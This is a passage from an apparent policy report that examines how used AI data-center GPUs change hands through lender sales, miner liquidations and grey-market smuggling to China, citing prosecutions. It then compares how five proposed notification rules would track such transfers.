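Before the sale, the lender has to notify the borrower, and it should also search the public register and notify other lenders with a claim. Ten days' notice is always long enough for business equipment, and in March 2026 a federal court in New York held that a shorter period can also be reasonable (Mayer Brown, 2026). Notifying the borrower after the sale doesn't count, according to a later Mayer Brown note.

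These notices are a poor substitute for a report to an authority. The New Hampshire General Court's *Notification of Disposition of Collateral*, a standard form, has a space to "describe collateral", which a lender could fill with "128 H100 GPUs". The New York State Senate publishes the same form with a provision that no particular phrasing is required. The form can't name the buyer because the lender sends it before the sale. For a private sale, it gives only a date after which the sale may happen. But Mayer Brown's note describes a ruling that an open-ended "on or after" notice is not reasonable, so lenders may become more precise about dates.

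A public auction is somewhat more visible, but the terms of one auction on DailyDAC allow the lender to postpone it without publishing a new notice. The lender also sells "AS IS, WHERE IS" and makes no promises about the goods, so a buyer of GPUs on those terms would get no assurance about their history. Many distressed sales "are not widely advertised", according to DailyDAC, which sells subscriptions to people looking for them.

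Prices in lender sales are a weak guide to market prices. Courts applying New York law have upheld sales at half of fair market value or more, and in the March case the lender had obtained 78%. At 78%, the startup's GPUs would sell for $2.2 million, enough to repay the $2 million loan and leave about $200,000 before costs. At 50%, they would sell for $1.4 million, leaving the lender $600,000 short. Once an offer covers the debt, the lender gains little by waiting for a better one, since any surplus goes to someone else.

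A lender can also bid the money it is owed instead of paying cash. In the bankruptcy of the startup Ample, the lender Twelve Bridge contributed a $2 million "credit bid" to a joint purchase and received a convertible note from the other buyer, according to Bondoro's *Ample*. The sale covered intellectual property and related equipment, not GPUs. If a lender acquired GPUs through a credit bid, the court file would show a price, but that price would be weak evidence of what a buyer would pay in cash.

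Some lenders may prefer to rent out the hardware rather than sell it. Under a $5 billion debt facility from June 2025, lenders to Musk's AI company xAI can take over its 200,000-GPU Colossus cluster after a default and rent it out until they have recovered their money. McNulty (2026), in *Nobody knows what a used GPU cluster is worth*, doubts that they would want to, because a cluster's value depends on the engineers who know how to keep it working, and they could leave. If the lenders did take over the cluster, a new operator could control the GPUs without any sale.

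Lenders could keep better records than most sellers, because they have reason to check that their collateral exists. Bird & Bird's *GPU-Based Financing in the Global Data Center Market* describes advanced loan structures that include checks on legal title, physical audits and protection against theft and loss. An auditor who matches serial numbers to machines produces the list an authority would want. But the arrangement in the paper also uses digital tokens as proof of ownership, which European property law generally doesn't recognize, so it may not be typical.

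Lenders have worried more about resale value than about identification. 9fin, a news service for debt markets, reports that CoreWeave's GPU-backed loans attracted investors partly because CoreWeave repays the principal in installments, so it owes less as the chips age. According to 9fin, a proposed $3 billion to $4 billion loan for a data center in Indonesia raised another problem. Some of the center's customers would be Chinese companies that can rent time on the chips but face legal restrictions on buying them. If the borrower defaulted, the companies that most need the chips might therefore be unable to buy them. A sale to anyone else could still need a US license, as a re-export or an in-country transfer.

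### Documented liquidations from 2024 to 2026

It is hard to find a published case from these years that gives the number of GPUs, the price and the buyer. The closest example is a small auction in Munich with a viewing on March 31, 2026. Auktionspunkt's *High-Performance-Hardware* lists eight 80 GB A100s and a QMWare computing node, and describes the equipment as coming from professional data centers. The notice doesn't name the previous owner or explain why the equipment was for sale, so this may not have been an insolvency. It also doesn't give the final price, the buyer or any serial numbers. At the mid-2026 price of $7,000 to $10,000 for a tested A100, the eight would have been worth $56,000 to $80,000.

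Genesis Cloud, another Munich company, also appears to have failed. In this case the hardware's owner is publicly known, but what happened to the hardware isn't. The company rented out consumer graphics cards from 2021 and added H100s in November 2023. Bizety's *The Fall of Neocloud Provider Genesis Cloud* reports that it was in liquidation, based on a Reddit post and the letters "i.L." after the company's name on its own website. Those letters mean that a German company is being wound up, which can happen without insolvency.

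Genesis Cloud had raised only $6.6 million. At Bizety's price of $25,000 to $30,000 per H100, that would have bought 220 to 264 GPUs, with nothing left for servers or staff. If the company operated many more than that, it probably leased them or borrowed to buy them, and a leasing company or lender may have taken them when it failed. The only connection between the Genesis Cloud liquidation and the A100 auction is that they happened in the same city.

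A fuller case may well exist in a US court file. Federal bankruptcy dockets are organized by the debtor's name and case number, so anyone looking for H100 sales must first guess which failed companies owned some. The scarcity of published cases is therefore poor evidence that such sales are rare, but it does suggest that people who track the GPU market can miss even sales with public paperwork.

### The mining sell-off of 2022

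The best-known mass sale of GPUs involved mostly gaming cards. Owners of graphics cards used to earn money from the cryptocurrency Ethereum by performing vast numbers of calculations to secure its network, a method called proof of work. On September 15, 2022, a change known as the Merge ended GPU mining on Ethereum by switching the network to proof of stake, in which participants secure it by depositing their own coins.

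Some miners moved to smaller currencies such as Ravencoin and Ergo, but these couldn't support everyone. BigDataSupply's *Bulk Buyers of AI GPUs* says mining profits fell by 80%, but gives no source. Other miners sold their cards or used them for other work. Prices for used cards had already been falling for months, along with cryptocurrency prices and in anticipation of the change. Buyers were also wary of cards that had run day and night, although many miners had lowered the voltage to save power, which also reduces heat.

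The number of cards sold is unknown, but the network's total speed gives a rough idea of how many were mining. Just before the Merge, miners performed roughly 900 trillion calculations, called hashes, per second. BigDataSupply lists Nvidia's RTX 3080 gaming card at about 112 million hashes per second, so the total was equivalent to about eight million RTX 3080s. Miners also used many slower cards and some machines built only for mining, and not all of them sold their hardware.

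An AI-chip rule would have covered very few of those sales. An RTX 3080 performs about 119 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, which gives it a total processing performance of about 1,900, far below the export-control threshold of 4,800. The later RTX 4090 exceeds the threshold, at about 5,300. It went on sale in October 2022, too late for Ethereum mining, but BigDataSupply calls it the current high-end choice for miners. A rule based only on the performance threshold would therefore cover some gaming cards and their owners. Lawmakers could avoid this by limiting the rule to chips designed or sold for data centers.

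Nvidia also made cards specifically for mining. One of them, the CMP 170HX, uses GA100, the same chip design as the A100 data-center GPU, but it has only 8 GB of memory, and Nvidia disabled much of the chip's capability. The auction house Surplex has offered a server with four of these cards and advertised it for running AI models. A rule that listed chip designs would include the CMP 170HX, but one based on performance might not.

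### Miners that moved to AI computing

Most large crypto mining companies today mine Bitcoin. GPUs stopped being competitive for this about a decade ago, and Bitcoin miners now use special-purpose chips called ASICs, which can't run AI models. A miner that switches to AI can keep its power connection and some of its buildings, but it has to sell or scrap its ASICs, and a rule for AI chips wouldn't cover those sales.

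BigDataSupply counts eight listed Bitcoin miners that plan to move at least partly into AI, including Core Scientific, Riot and Bitfarms. In June 2026 the data-center developer AiOnX agreed to pay $500 million for a major stake in the miner Genesis Digital Assets, whose sites it plans to turn into AI centers for large cloud companies (Amir 2026, *A top data center provider is spending $500 million*).

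Many crypto miners house GPUs that other companies own. Core Scientific, for example, provides buildings and power for GPUs that belong to CoreWeave, which started as an Ethereum miner. When CoreWeave retires those GPUs, it will be the seller, even though they will leave from Core Scientific's site. A count of GPUs at former mines would therefore greatly overstate how many the miners could sell.

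Other miners buy GPUs and rent them out, so they will eventually have hardware to sell. It is unclear whether any listed miner has yet sold a large number of data-center GPUs. H100 rents recovered during 2026, which gave owners a good reason to delay selling.

A corporate reorganization can also put GPUs under another company's name. Applied Digital, which began by hosting Bitcoin miners, had both an AI data-center business and a cloud business that sold computing time. In May 2026, according to *The Applied Digital Files* (Zitron, 2026), it separated the cloud business by merging it with Ekso Bionics, a struggling maker of exoskeletons, and took about 97% of the shares in the resulting company, ChronoScale. The GPUs' legal owner didn't change if they stayed in the same subsidiary, but if one subsidiary transferred them to another, a strict change-of-owner rule would require a report even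 though Applied Digital still controlled them.

### A listed miner and a private operator

A company listed in the United States publishes its accounts every quarter, and its cash-flow statement normally shows how much it received from selling equipment. It must also announce within four business days any disposal outside its ordinary business that exceeds 10% of its total assets. A miner with $2 billion of assets could sell 1,000 H100s for $22 million, about 1% of its assets, without announcing it. At that price, it would have to sell roughly 9,000 to reach 10%.

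The smaller sale would appear in the accounts some weeks later, probably in the same line as proceeds from old ASICs. The company might choose to tell investors more, but they have little use for serial numbers and seldom need to know the buyer. Still, if a miner's accounts included a large equipment sale that it had not reported, an authority could ask the company what it had sold.

A private operator with eight A100 servers publishes no accounts. It can sell all 64 GPUs to a dealer, send one invoice for "used servers" and close its website. The dealer and the operator's bank will have records of the payment, and the operator has to account for the sale in its taxes, but none of these records has to identify the chips.

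Poolin's bankruptcy shows how little may be public about a private company's equipment sales while it is solvent. According to TheEnergyMag's *Poolin Files Chapter 11, Lines Up $52M Sale* (2026), Poolin's bankruptcy papers disclosed about $8.8 million in losses on equipment sales from fiscal 2023 through fiscal 2025. The equipment was probably mostly ASICs, since Poolin mined Bitcoin. The figures are unaudited, and the loss doesn't show how much equipment was sold. Poolin could have sold equipment with a book value of $10 million for $1.2 million, or equipment with a book value of $40 million for $31.2 million. The court later approved affiliates of the listed miner Hut 8 as buyers of the Texas sites and named back-up bidders, but the buyers of the equipment sold earlier may never become public.

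## Grey-market traders

Grey-market traders sell GPUs outside the maker's authorized channels. Their sales can be legal where they take place and still break US export rules. For example, a dealer who buys GPUs from a closing company may resell them to someone who plans to send them abroad without a license. The best-documented trade is with China. Exporters have needed a license to send chips such as the A100 there since October 2022. Reporters have mostly covered the Chinese end of this trade, while prosecutors have mostly described the American end.

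### Who takes part

The American sellers in the court cases are often small hardware companies. Nvidia's resellers include so many small firms that an order from one more unknown company doesn't look strange.

Middlemen do much the same job as ordinary agents, but for buyers who can't order through authorized channels. According to Fortune (2026), in March 2024 Matthew Kelly, a marketing executive from New York, allegedly texted his business partner a draft pitch for recruiting partners to help move Nvidia GPUs to buyers in China. The draft described the business as "lucrative".

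A front company buys hardware in its own name for someone else. It can be anything from little more than a registration to a real business with staff and customers. A source quoted in The Economist's *How China is still getting its hands on Nvidia’s gear* says that goods often pass through several front companies and jurisdictions, which obscures their origin.

Some participants may know very little about the trade. In *Criminal Complaint* (2025), the BIS agent Fox described an American warehouse company that handled GPUs for a Chinese logistics firm and typically received orders listing only the number, weight and dimensions of the pallets. At the smallest scale, a Chinese student received $600 for carrying six Nvidia chips through Singapore customs, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by Semafor in July 2024.

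### One sale under two legal systems

The Financial Times' *Nvidia AI chips worth $1B smuggled to China after Trump export controls*, based on sales contracts, company filings and interviews, reports that receiving and selling restricted Nvidia chips is legal in China. A Shenzhen trader can therefore sell an H100 server to a local start-up with a contract and an invoice. The server is still controlled under US export rules, and the sale may violate them if the trader knows the server entered China without the required license.

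Avellar and Grunewald explain that BIS can impose a civil penalty on a foreign trader without another government's help, but a criminal case requires an arrest and usually an extradition. China has no extradition treaty with the United States, so a trader who stays there is unlikely to face an American trial.

Sellers in China therefore have less reason to hide. The Wall Street Journal's 2024 investigation, as Semafor summarized it, found more than 70 distributors who openly advertised what they said were Nvidia products. Some of their customers are public institutions. ARPU's *US Export Controls Fail to Stop Flow of Nvidia AI Chips* cites procurement contracts under which at least two universities, in Shenzhen and Wuhan, received six servers with restricted chips. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, also used Chinese government records to identify direct purchases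 by universities and research institutions as one of three likely routes. Although details in procurement documents are often blacked out, the final sale of a smuggled server in China may still leave a better public record than the lawful sale of a used one in the United States.

A restricted chip found in China may have been imported legally rather than smuggled. Chinese companies could buy A100s freely until the export controls began in 2022, and the US government has licensed some later exports of other models.

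### What Gamers Nexus found

The most detailed account of the people in this trade is *THE NVIDIA AI GPU BLACK MARKET* (2025) by Gamers Nexus, a YouTube channel that normally reviews gaming hardware. It appeared as a video in August 2025 and as an article that December. The reporters booked 20 days of hotels in Hong Kong, Shenzhen, Zhengzhou, Huizhou, Taipei and other cities, and recorded over 12 hours of interviews with middlemen, owners of small trading companies, users and repairers. In Hong Kong they saw a pile of GPUs that are now under export control, and met a professor who stressed that the GPUs had been "legally obtained". Several people answered the same question with a Chinese idiom for turning a blind eye.

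The reporters also spoke to a Chinese national living in the United States who bought video cards, stripped them and shipped the GPUs to Chinese companies. One of the channel's viewers met another smuggler, nicknamed "The Plug", who drove around several western states with a GPU testing rig in his Prius. He was probably buying used cards from people he didn't know, since he carried equipment to test them. This is some of the best evidence that secondhand GPUs enter the trade, but the cards may have been gaming models rather than data-center GPUs.

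Gamers Nexus distinguishes the repair shops from the smugglers. The shops salvage valuable chips from dead boards and rebuild the cards, sometimes with more memory than any version Nvidia sells. They take whatever work comes in, and some of it involves export-controlled GPUs. The memory upgrades must mostly be for gaming and workstation cards, because the A100 and H100 have their memory in the same package as the processor, where a repairer can't easily add more.

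Repairs matter for a notification rule because a GPU's serial number belongs to the board, and a shop may move a working chip to another board. An authority tracing the old number would then find a scrapped board, or nothing. The private key that Nvidia builds into the H100 and later chips would move with the chip, so a registry based on that key could still recognize it. Such repairs also make "broken" a doubtful reason to remove a GPU from a registry, since a repairer may be able to reuse the chip, its most valuable part.

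The investigation is good evidence of how the trade works and what its participants think of it, but poor evidence of its size. Each contact led the reporters to at least one other, so they met a connected group of people willing to talk. Some interviewees had reasons to boast or to play down their role. The outlet wrote the story as entertainment, financed it partly through viewers and merchandise, and got no reply from the US Commerce Department. Its claim that the market is worth billions of dollars a year needs support from other sources. Some comes from the Financial Times, which investigated the trade and estimated it at $1 billion in chips over three months of 2025, according to Engadget's *$1 billion of NVIDIA AI chips were reportedly sold in China*.

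### Prices in China

Export controls didn't always make chips in China much more expensive. Semafor reported a price of around $300,000 for a server with eight high-end chips in 2024. ARPU reported that a server with eight H200s, the successor to the H100, sold for about $250,000 in 2025, a modest premium over the world price. Some sellers told customers they could deliver dozens of servers at once or hundreds within a month, which means supply was plentiful if the offers were genuine.

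James reports that by June 2026 five-year-old A100 servers had tripled in price, to as much as $82,000, after a crackdown on smuggling and a freeze at customs. Buyers who couldn't get newer chips bid up the older servers and adapted gaming GPUs for AI work.

A tripling to $82,000 implies an earlier price of about $27,000. If each server held eight GPUs, the price rose from roughly $3,400 to $10,250 per GPU. The earlier price is well below the $7,000 to $10,000 that a tested 80 GB A100 cost in the United States in mid-2026, so smuggling one to China before the crackdown offered little profit. Smuggling may have become more profitable afterwards. Core 4's asking price on eBay is equivalent to about $50,000 for eight 40 GB A100s and their share of the other equipment, which is $32,000 less than the top Chinese price. Shipping, middlemen and the risk of arrest would reduce the profit, and most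 Chinese sales were presumably below the top price.

A server that was five years old in June 2026 dates from about 2021, before the controls, so much of the trading could have been between Chinese owners who had imported their hardware legally. The price rise is good evidence of scarcity in China, but it doesn't show that used A100s were arriving from abroad.

### The main prosecutions of 2025 and 2026

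In August 2025, federal agents arrested two people who ran ALX Solutions, a company in El Monte, California. In *Two Chinese Nationals Arrested on Federal Complaint*, the U.S. Department of Justice accuses them of exporting AI chips worth tens of millions of dollars to China. Investigators identified at least 21 shipments to freight companies in Singapore and Malaysia. Those companies never paid ALX, which instead received money from Hong Kong and China, including $1 million from one Chinese company in January 2024. The defendants entered no pleas at their first hearing.

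In a Florida case that followed in November, prosecutors allege that Brian Raymond, a hardware reseller from Huntsville, Alabama, supplied GPUs through his electronics company. The U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2025) names him and three other defendants. Two of the others, Hon Ning Ho and Cham Li, controlled Janford Realtor, a Tampa company that allegedly bought GPUs for China and never took part in a real-estate deal. According to the indictment, two exports delivered 400 A100s to China between October 2024 and January 2025. Authorities stopped two more, which involved 50 H200s and ten HPE supercomputers containing H100s.

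Press accounts of the Florida case differ from the official one. OODA Loop describes four Americans led by Raymond and transactions worth $3.89 million. The Justice Department lists two US citizens and two Chinese nationals, charges Ho with more offenses than Raymond, and gives $3.89 million as the amount wired from China, not the value of the hardware. According to Fortune (2025), the indictment also mentions purchases from another US company, so Raymond wasn't the only alleged source.

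Alan Hao Hsu and his company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty on October 10, 2025, to smuggling and unlawful export activities after a Houston investigation, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*. They exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 GPUs and received more than $50 million that originated in China. Hsu faced up to ten years in prison at a sentencing set for February 2026.

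The Wire China reports that Hsu initially agreed to buy over 7,000 GPUs from the server maker Lenovo for about $160 million. That figure is the value of the initial order, not of what reached China. Fox's affidavit describes a Houston company, evidently Hao Global, that bought at least $60 million of GPUs from a global technology company. Some of the original order may never have been delivered.

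The government also charged two other men in the Houston investigation. Fanyue Gong, the owner of a New York technology company, allegedly ran warehouses where workers replaced Nvidia's labels before export. Benlin Yuan, who headed the Virginia subsidiary of a Chinese IT company, allegedly arranged for people to inspect GPUs and helped prepare a false story for US authorities. These are Justice Department allegations, and Hsu's guilty plea doesn't prove them.

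The largest case concerns Super Micro, a server maker in San Jose. In March 2026, prosecutors charged its co-founder, Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, along with Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, with conspiring to divert servers to China. A Southeast Asian company had ordered about $2.5 billion of servers, according to The Washington Times (2026), and $510 million of these allegedly reached China, according to *Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China* (Dennis, 2026). An FBI official says in the U.S. Department of Justice's announcement that the defendants hid the real customers behind this "pass-through company" and staged bogus equipment for inventory audits.

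Sun has pleaded guilty, as Constantin reported in *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (2026). He has agreed to testify if prosecutors ask, and a court will sentence him in September 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026). Liaw has pleaded not guilty and is due in court in May 2027. Chang, who used to manage Super Micro's Taiwan business, is still at large. Neither Super Micro nor Nvidia is a defendant.

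Later in March, prosecutors charged Kelly, his business partner Stanley Yi Zheng and another American with conspiring to send servers to China through a company in Thailand. CRN's *US Indicts Three In Second Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Case* reports that they allegedly tried to get the servers from a hardware company in California. Nvidia told CRN that the would-be smugglers had failed its checks and received no GPUs from it.

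In the newest case, authorities arrested Greg Lui, the head of Earthmade Computer in California, in October 2026. They accuse him of helping to smuggle over $300 million of servers, according to Law360's *Feds Claim Calif. Man Smuggled $300M In Servers To China*. The servers allegedly traveled through Malaysia and Singapore (Uko 2026, *California tech CEO arrested, faces up to 20 years in prison*) with false paperwork. Dennis reports $176 million in related wire payments.

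Dennis adds up four of these cases to get $974 million in diverted hardware. That total is very rough because it includes the Florida wire payments and Hsu's unsuccessful exports.

Prosecutors in Asia have also brought cases. In Singapore, Alan Wei Zhaolun of Aperia Group pleaded not guilty to fraud in July 2026 (Hess, 2026, *Exec pleads no guilty in Singapore over alleged smuggling of Nvidia chips*). Prosecutors say he and three others misrepresented themselves to obtain servers, then rerouted them to China. In Taiwan, prosecutors indicted nine people in August 2026, alleging that 74 of 130 servers with Nvidia's recent B300 chips entered China, EconoTimes reports.

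### Were the chips new or used?

In announcing the Florida, Houston and El Monte cases, the Justice Department didn't say whether the chips were new or used, probably because export law treats both alike. That usually has to be inferred from where the sellers got the chips.

| Case | Hardware | Apparent source | New or used? | Last reported status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALX Solutions | AI chips worth tens of millions of dollars | Not stated | Unknown | Two people charged |
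| Florida | 400 A100s exported; H100 systems and 50 H200s stopped | Official channels, through a reseller | Probably new | Four people indicted |
| Hao Global | H100s and H200s, up to $160 million | Lenovo | Almost certainly new | Guilty pleas by Hsu and the company |
| Gong and Yuan | A100s, H100s and H200s | Intermediaries and buyers acting for others | Unclear, especially for the A100s | Both charged |
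| Super Micro | Servers, $510 million allegedly to China | The manufacturer | New | One guilty plea, one not-guilty plea, one defendant at large |
| Zheng and Kelly | Servers sought through a Thai company | A California hardware company | Probably new | Three people charged |
| Earthmade | Servers, over $300 million | Not stated | Probably new, given the amount | Owner arrested |

Some defendants' legal status may have changed since these reports. By December 1, 2026, EconoTimes had reported guilty pleas, judgments and one ruling that excluded key evidence across five cases, but Sun was the only defendant it named as having pleaded guilty.

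In the Florida case, the evidence that the chips were new is OODA Loop's statement that Raymond's company, Bitworks, acquired them legally from official channels. We can't tell from the price whether they were new. If the $3.89 million had paid only for the 400 A100s, each would have cost about $9,700, which is plausible for a new or used one. Hsu's agreed price of about $23,000 per GPU is also close to what a used H100 cost in 2026.

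Earthmade's hardware was probably new, because few sellers could have supplied that much used equipment. At $180,000 each, the top of Luxor's range for a used H100 server, $300 million would buy nearly 1,700 servers containing over 13,000 GPUs. The A100 modules and baseboards in Fox's affidavit are the most likely to have been used. By 2025 the A100 was five years old, and the alleged network bought through intermediaries who could have found stock anywhere. But distributors might still have had new, unsold A100s.

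No major case clearly involves used data-center GPUs, and several clearly or probably involve new ones. The prosecutions are strong evidence that smugglers get chips from manufacturers and their distributors, but little direct evidence that the secondhand market is a major source for China. The billions of dollars at issue in the Super Micro case therefore do not by themselves justify monitoring used sales.

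The Financial Times found that the B200 had become the most sought-after chip on China's black market, and that several distributors began selling it in May 2025. According to Barkr, B200s didn't appear on the used market in large numbers until early 2026, so those sold before then must have been almost entirely new. This makes commercial sense because a company training AI models wants many identical, current chips, which are easier to order from a manufacturer than to collect from used-equipment dealers.

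The used trade may still be larger than the court cases suggest. Investigators can trace a large order of new servers through the records of a cooperative manufacturer. A few used modules bought from a dealer leave fewer records and attract less attention, so prosecutions would probably be rare even if such sales were common.

Estimates of the whole trade are also inconclusive. Grunewald estimated that smuggled American chips provided between a tenth and a half of China's capacity for training AI models in 2024, according to The Economist. The research group Epoch AI collected allegations of diverted or missing chips from 2024 and 2025. The alleged total was equivalent in computing power to almost 300,000 H100 chips, far more than the US cases describe.

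Epoch AI made a second estimate from reports on how many vendors were selling in China and how large their deals were. It overlaps with the estimate based on diversion, which gives both some support. But several vendors can offer the same server, as brokers do in the United States, and some of the chips on sale may have entered China legally before 2022. Neither method was designed to separate new chips from used ones.

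### Where lawful used stock could enter

Used GPUs can most easily enter the grey market through a domestic sale to a buyer who hides a plan to export them. Hsu's case shows how this method worked with new chips. CyberScoop reports that Hao Global had leads from Chinese buyers but bought the chips under the pretense of reselling them lawfully to American customers. Lenovo called the deal a "standard U.S. domestic sale" to a customer who had falsified his identity, paperwork and compliance assurances. According to The Wire China, the court documents do not indicate that Lenovo took part in the smuggling.

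A small dealer in used hardware may ask for little more than payment, whereas Lenovo had at least asked for assurances. The trader in Dallas who bought the 32 H100 modules from Virginia could sell them to a Houston company that says it is building a small data center. He would deliver them within Texas and receive a domestic bank transfer, and he would break no export rule unless he had reason to suspect the buyer. The Houston company could then ship the modules abroad under a false description.

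Much of what exposed the alleged smugglers would be invisible to this trader. Companies that weren't receiving the goods paid ALX, not whoever had supplied its chips. The Houston company in Fox's affidavit received some of its money from China through front companies, but its supplier would have seen only the Houston company's own payment. The delivery address might be more revealing. In March 2025, GPUs that the company had scheduled for pickup at its supplier's distribution center arrived a day later at a logistics warehouse in New York, at the request of a Chinese logistics firm. But many honest buyers also use warehouses, and buyers who collect the goods themselves needn't give an address.

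Used GPUs can also enter the grey market after an export that looked lawful. In a Los Angeles case, according to EconoTimes, the paperwork for shipments to Malaysia and Singapore appeared valid when they left the United States because those destinations didn't require a license at the time. On November 16, 2026, the Commerce Department announced that exports of advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil would need a license unless the buyer has its headquarters in the United States. Under that requirement, an American reseller shipping used H100s to a Malaysian company would have to name the customer in a license application.

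The new requirement doesn't apply to sales inside the United States. It may make them more attractive to smugglers, since a front company with an American headquarters might qualify for the exemption when it ships the GPUs abroad.

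## Which sellers each rule would reach

A Texas dealer who unknowingly sells H100s to a front company does not have to report the sale today. Whether a notification rule would change that depends on which of the five designs became law. Even a seller covered by the rule might not report, either because they had never heard of it or because nobody would notice if they ignored it.

### Five rules and eight kinds of seller

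Each entry in the table gives, in order, whether the duty applies, whether the seller would probably know of it, and how an authority could tell that the seller had ignored it. "Audit" means an inspection of the seller's books, "buyer" or "supplier" means that a report from that company would reveal the seller's failure to comply, and "owner check" means asking the registered owner to produce the chip. A single "no" means that the duty doesn't apply. The table assumes an American law that has no minimum lot size and treats any business that buys covered GPUs to resell them as a dealer. For the registry, it also assumes that the chips are already enrolled.

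| Seller | License-holder reporting | Dealer reporting | Every seller reports | Both sides confirm | Registry from the factory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ITAD firm or dealer that owns its stock | Only for its own licensed exports; yes; no | Yes; yes; audit | Yes; yes; audit | Yes; yes; buyer | Yes; yes; owner check |
| Agent, exchange or ITAD firm selling on consignment | No | No | No | No | No |
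| Cloud company, listed miner or leasing company | Only for its own licensed exports; yes; no | No | Yes; yes; audit | Yes; yes; buyer | Yes; yes; owner check |
| Startup, laboratory or private miner selling once | No | No | Yes; unlikely; no | Yes; likely; buyer | Yes; likely; owner check |
| Bankruptcy trustee or assignee | No | No | Unclear; likely; sometimes a court file | Unclear; likely; buyer | Unclear; likely; owner check |
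| Lender selling collateral | No | No | Unclear; likely; no | Unclear; likely; buyer | Unclear; likely; owner check |
| US front company that plans to export | No | Yes; yes; supplier | Yes; yes; supplier | Yes; yes; supplier | Yes; yes; owner check |
| Foreign reseller | Where it needs a US license; perhaps; no | Doubtful; unlikely; no | Doubtful; unlikely; no | Doubtful; unlikely; no | Doubtful; unlikely; no |

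An authority could rarely tell that a license holder had ignored its duty to report, because the duty begins only when the holder learns of a problem. Most license holders will never have anything to report, so a company that hides a diversion looks just like one that knows of none. To prove a violation, investigators would need emails showing what the company knew.

Agents escape all five designs because the duty falls on the owner, and so do ITAD firms when they sell on consignment.

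Whether a one-off seller knows about the rule depends on how it got the GPUs. If only sellers report, a startup first encounters the rule on the day it sells, when it is probably busy with other problems. If buyers must confirm or register their purchases, the startup already has an account with the authority and a reason to report the sale, so that the GPUs are no longer recorded in its name. This works only for GPUs bought after the rule takes effect.

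Trustees and lenders are "unclear" because a rule written for owners who sell may not cover them. A lender that sells collateral usually transfers the borrower's ownership directly to the buyer and never owns the GPUs. A bankruptcy trustee sells property that belongs to the estate. An assignee becomes the owner, so whether the sale of the same 100 GPUs must be reported could depend on how the company closed.

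A front company will lie or ignore its duty to report, but an honest supplier that must also report would still link the front company's name to a list of serial numbers. Under dealer reporting, no one would report a front company's direct purchase from a closing startup, because the startup isn't a dealer and the front company would stay silent.

Foreign resellers are hard to reach under any rule design. Convergence Analysis' *Evaluating an AI Chip Registration Policy* found that US law already makes American organizations report some transfers, such as transfers of defense articles, but has no precedent for making two foreign companies report a sale to each other. The US government could extend its rules on foreign-made products and threaten to cut off companies that refuse to report, but Convergence Analysis expects allies to object strongly.

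### An invented example: 512 H100s

Suppose a failed startup sells 512 H100s to a broker, who buys them outright. At $22,000 each, they are worth $11.3 million. The broker sells 256 to a small American cloud company, 160 to a foreign reseller and the other 96 in 24 lots of four, which is how many GPUs some smaller servers hold. Assume for now that everyone obeys the law.

The startup makes one sale and the broker makes 26, for 27 transfers in all. The table shows how many of these transfers the authority would learn about under each rule, and for how many GPUs it could then name the current holder.

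| Rule | Transfers reported | GPUs with a known holder |
|---|---|---|
| License-holder reporting | 0 | 0, or 160 from a license application |
| Dealers report sales | 26 | 512 |
| Dealers report purchases and sales | 27 | 512 |
| Every seller reports | 27 | 512 |
| Every seller reports sales of 64 or more GPUs | 3 | 416 |
| Both sides confirm | 27, of which 26 confirmed | 512, of which 352 confirmed |
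| Registry of newly made chips only | 0 | 0 |

If dealers report only their sales, the authority doesn't learn about the startup's sale to the broker. It knows where all 512 GPUs went but not where the broker got them, so it couldn't tell if some were stolen. If dealers also had to report purchases, the authority would learn about the sale without the startup having to report anything. This would not help if the startup had sold directly to the cloud company, because neither of them is a dealer.

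With a threshold of 64 GPUs per sale, the authority would receive 24 fewer of the 27 reports but lose track of only 96 of the 512 GPUs, about 19%. Those 96 would appear to be in the broker's stock, because the startup reported selling him 512 and he reported selling 416. An official who noticed the difference could ask him about it. If the rule covered only dealers' sales, the startup's sale would also go unreported, and the authority would not know that the 96 GPUs existed.

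The threshold saves little money. At the earlier estimate of roughly $100 a report, the 24 omitted reports would have cost $2,400 and covered GPUs worth $2.1 million.

### What license-holder reporting would catch

The result for license holders depends on where the foreign reseller is. The Bureau of Industry and Security's interim rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on November 19 and created the new license requirement for Malaysia and four other countries. The rule also restores earlier license requirements for three groups of countries, which include China and the Gulf states, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

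If the reseller is in Malaysia, the broker needs a license, and BIS learns of the 160 GPUs from his application before they leave. Once he has the license, he must report any credible information that the GPUs have gone to the wrong place or user. If the reseller is in Japan, the broker normally needs no license and so has no duty to report this. Under this design, an ordinary sale doesn't produce a report in either case.

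The license requirement covers transfers within the five countries as well as shipments to them. A Malaysian reseller that sells the GPUs to another Malaysian company therefore needs its own US license, and in theory so does each later seller. But a trader who has never dealt with BIS may not apply for one.

The exemption for companies with an American headquarters or parent applies only if the exporter, re-exporter or transferor files reports. Current law already imposes this notification duty, but only for the five countries.

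Another part of the rule probably wouldn't cover the 160 GPUs. It requires a license if the seller knows that the chips are going to a data center that provides large amounts of computing to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. The threshold is a total processing performance of 12 million, or roughly 760 H100s at about 15,800 each, so the 160 would reach it only if the data center already provided such customers with about 600 more. Morrison Foerster points out that the control also applies to later transfers and changes of use, even if the company now holding the chips had no part in the original sale. A license-holder duty written in the same way would pass to each new owner of the GPUs instead of staying with the first exporter.

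None of this applies to the 352 GPUs that stay in the United States, which is consistent with what the sponsors of the pending bills want. According to Faisal, Senator Elizabeth Warren, who supports the bills, told the Senate hearing that "any chip that leaves the United States should be tagged".

### When the buyers resell

A year later, one of the 24 small buyers, a robotics laboratory, sells its four H100s to another laboratory. Under dealer reporting, nobody has to report the sale, so the authority's records still list the robotics laboratory as the holder. If the robotics laboratory trades the GPUs in to a dealer instead, the dealer's purchase report corrects the record.

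If every seller must report, a laboratory that resells its used GPUs must do so too, but it may well not know that. If it doesn't report the sale, the record will still list it as the owner. That outdated record has some value, because the laboratory probably still exists and may have kept the invoice. After two or three unreported sales, however, an investigator has to question each past owner in turn, which is the slow work that a notification rule was supposed to avoid.

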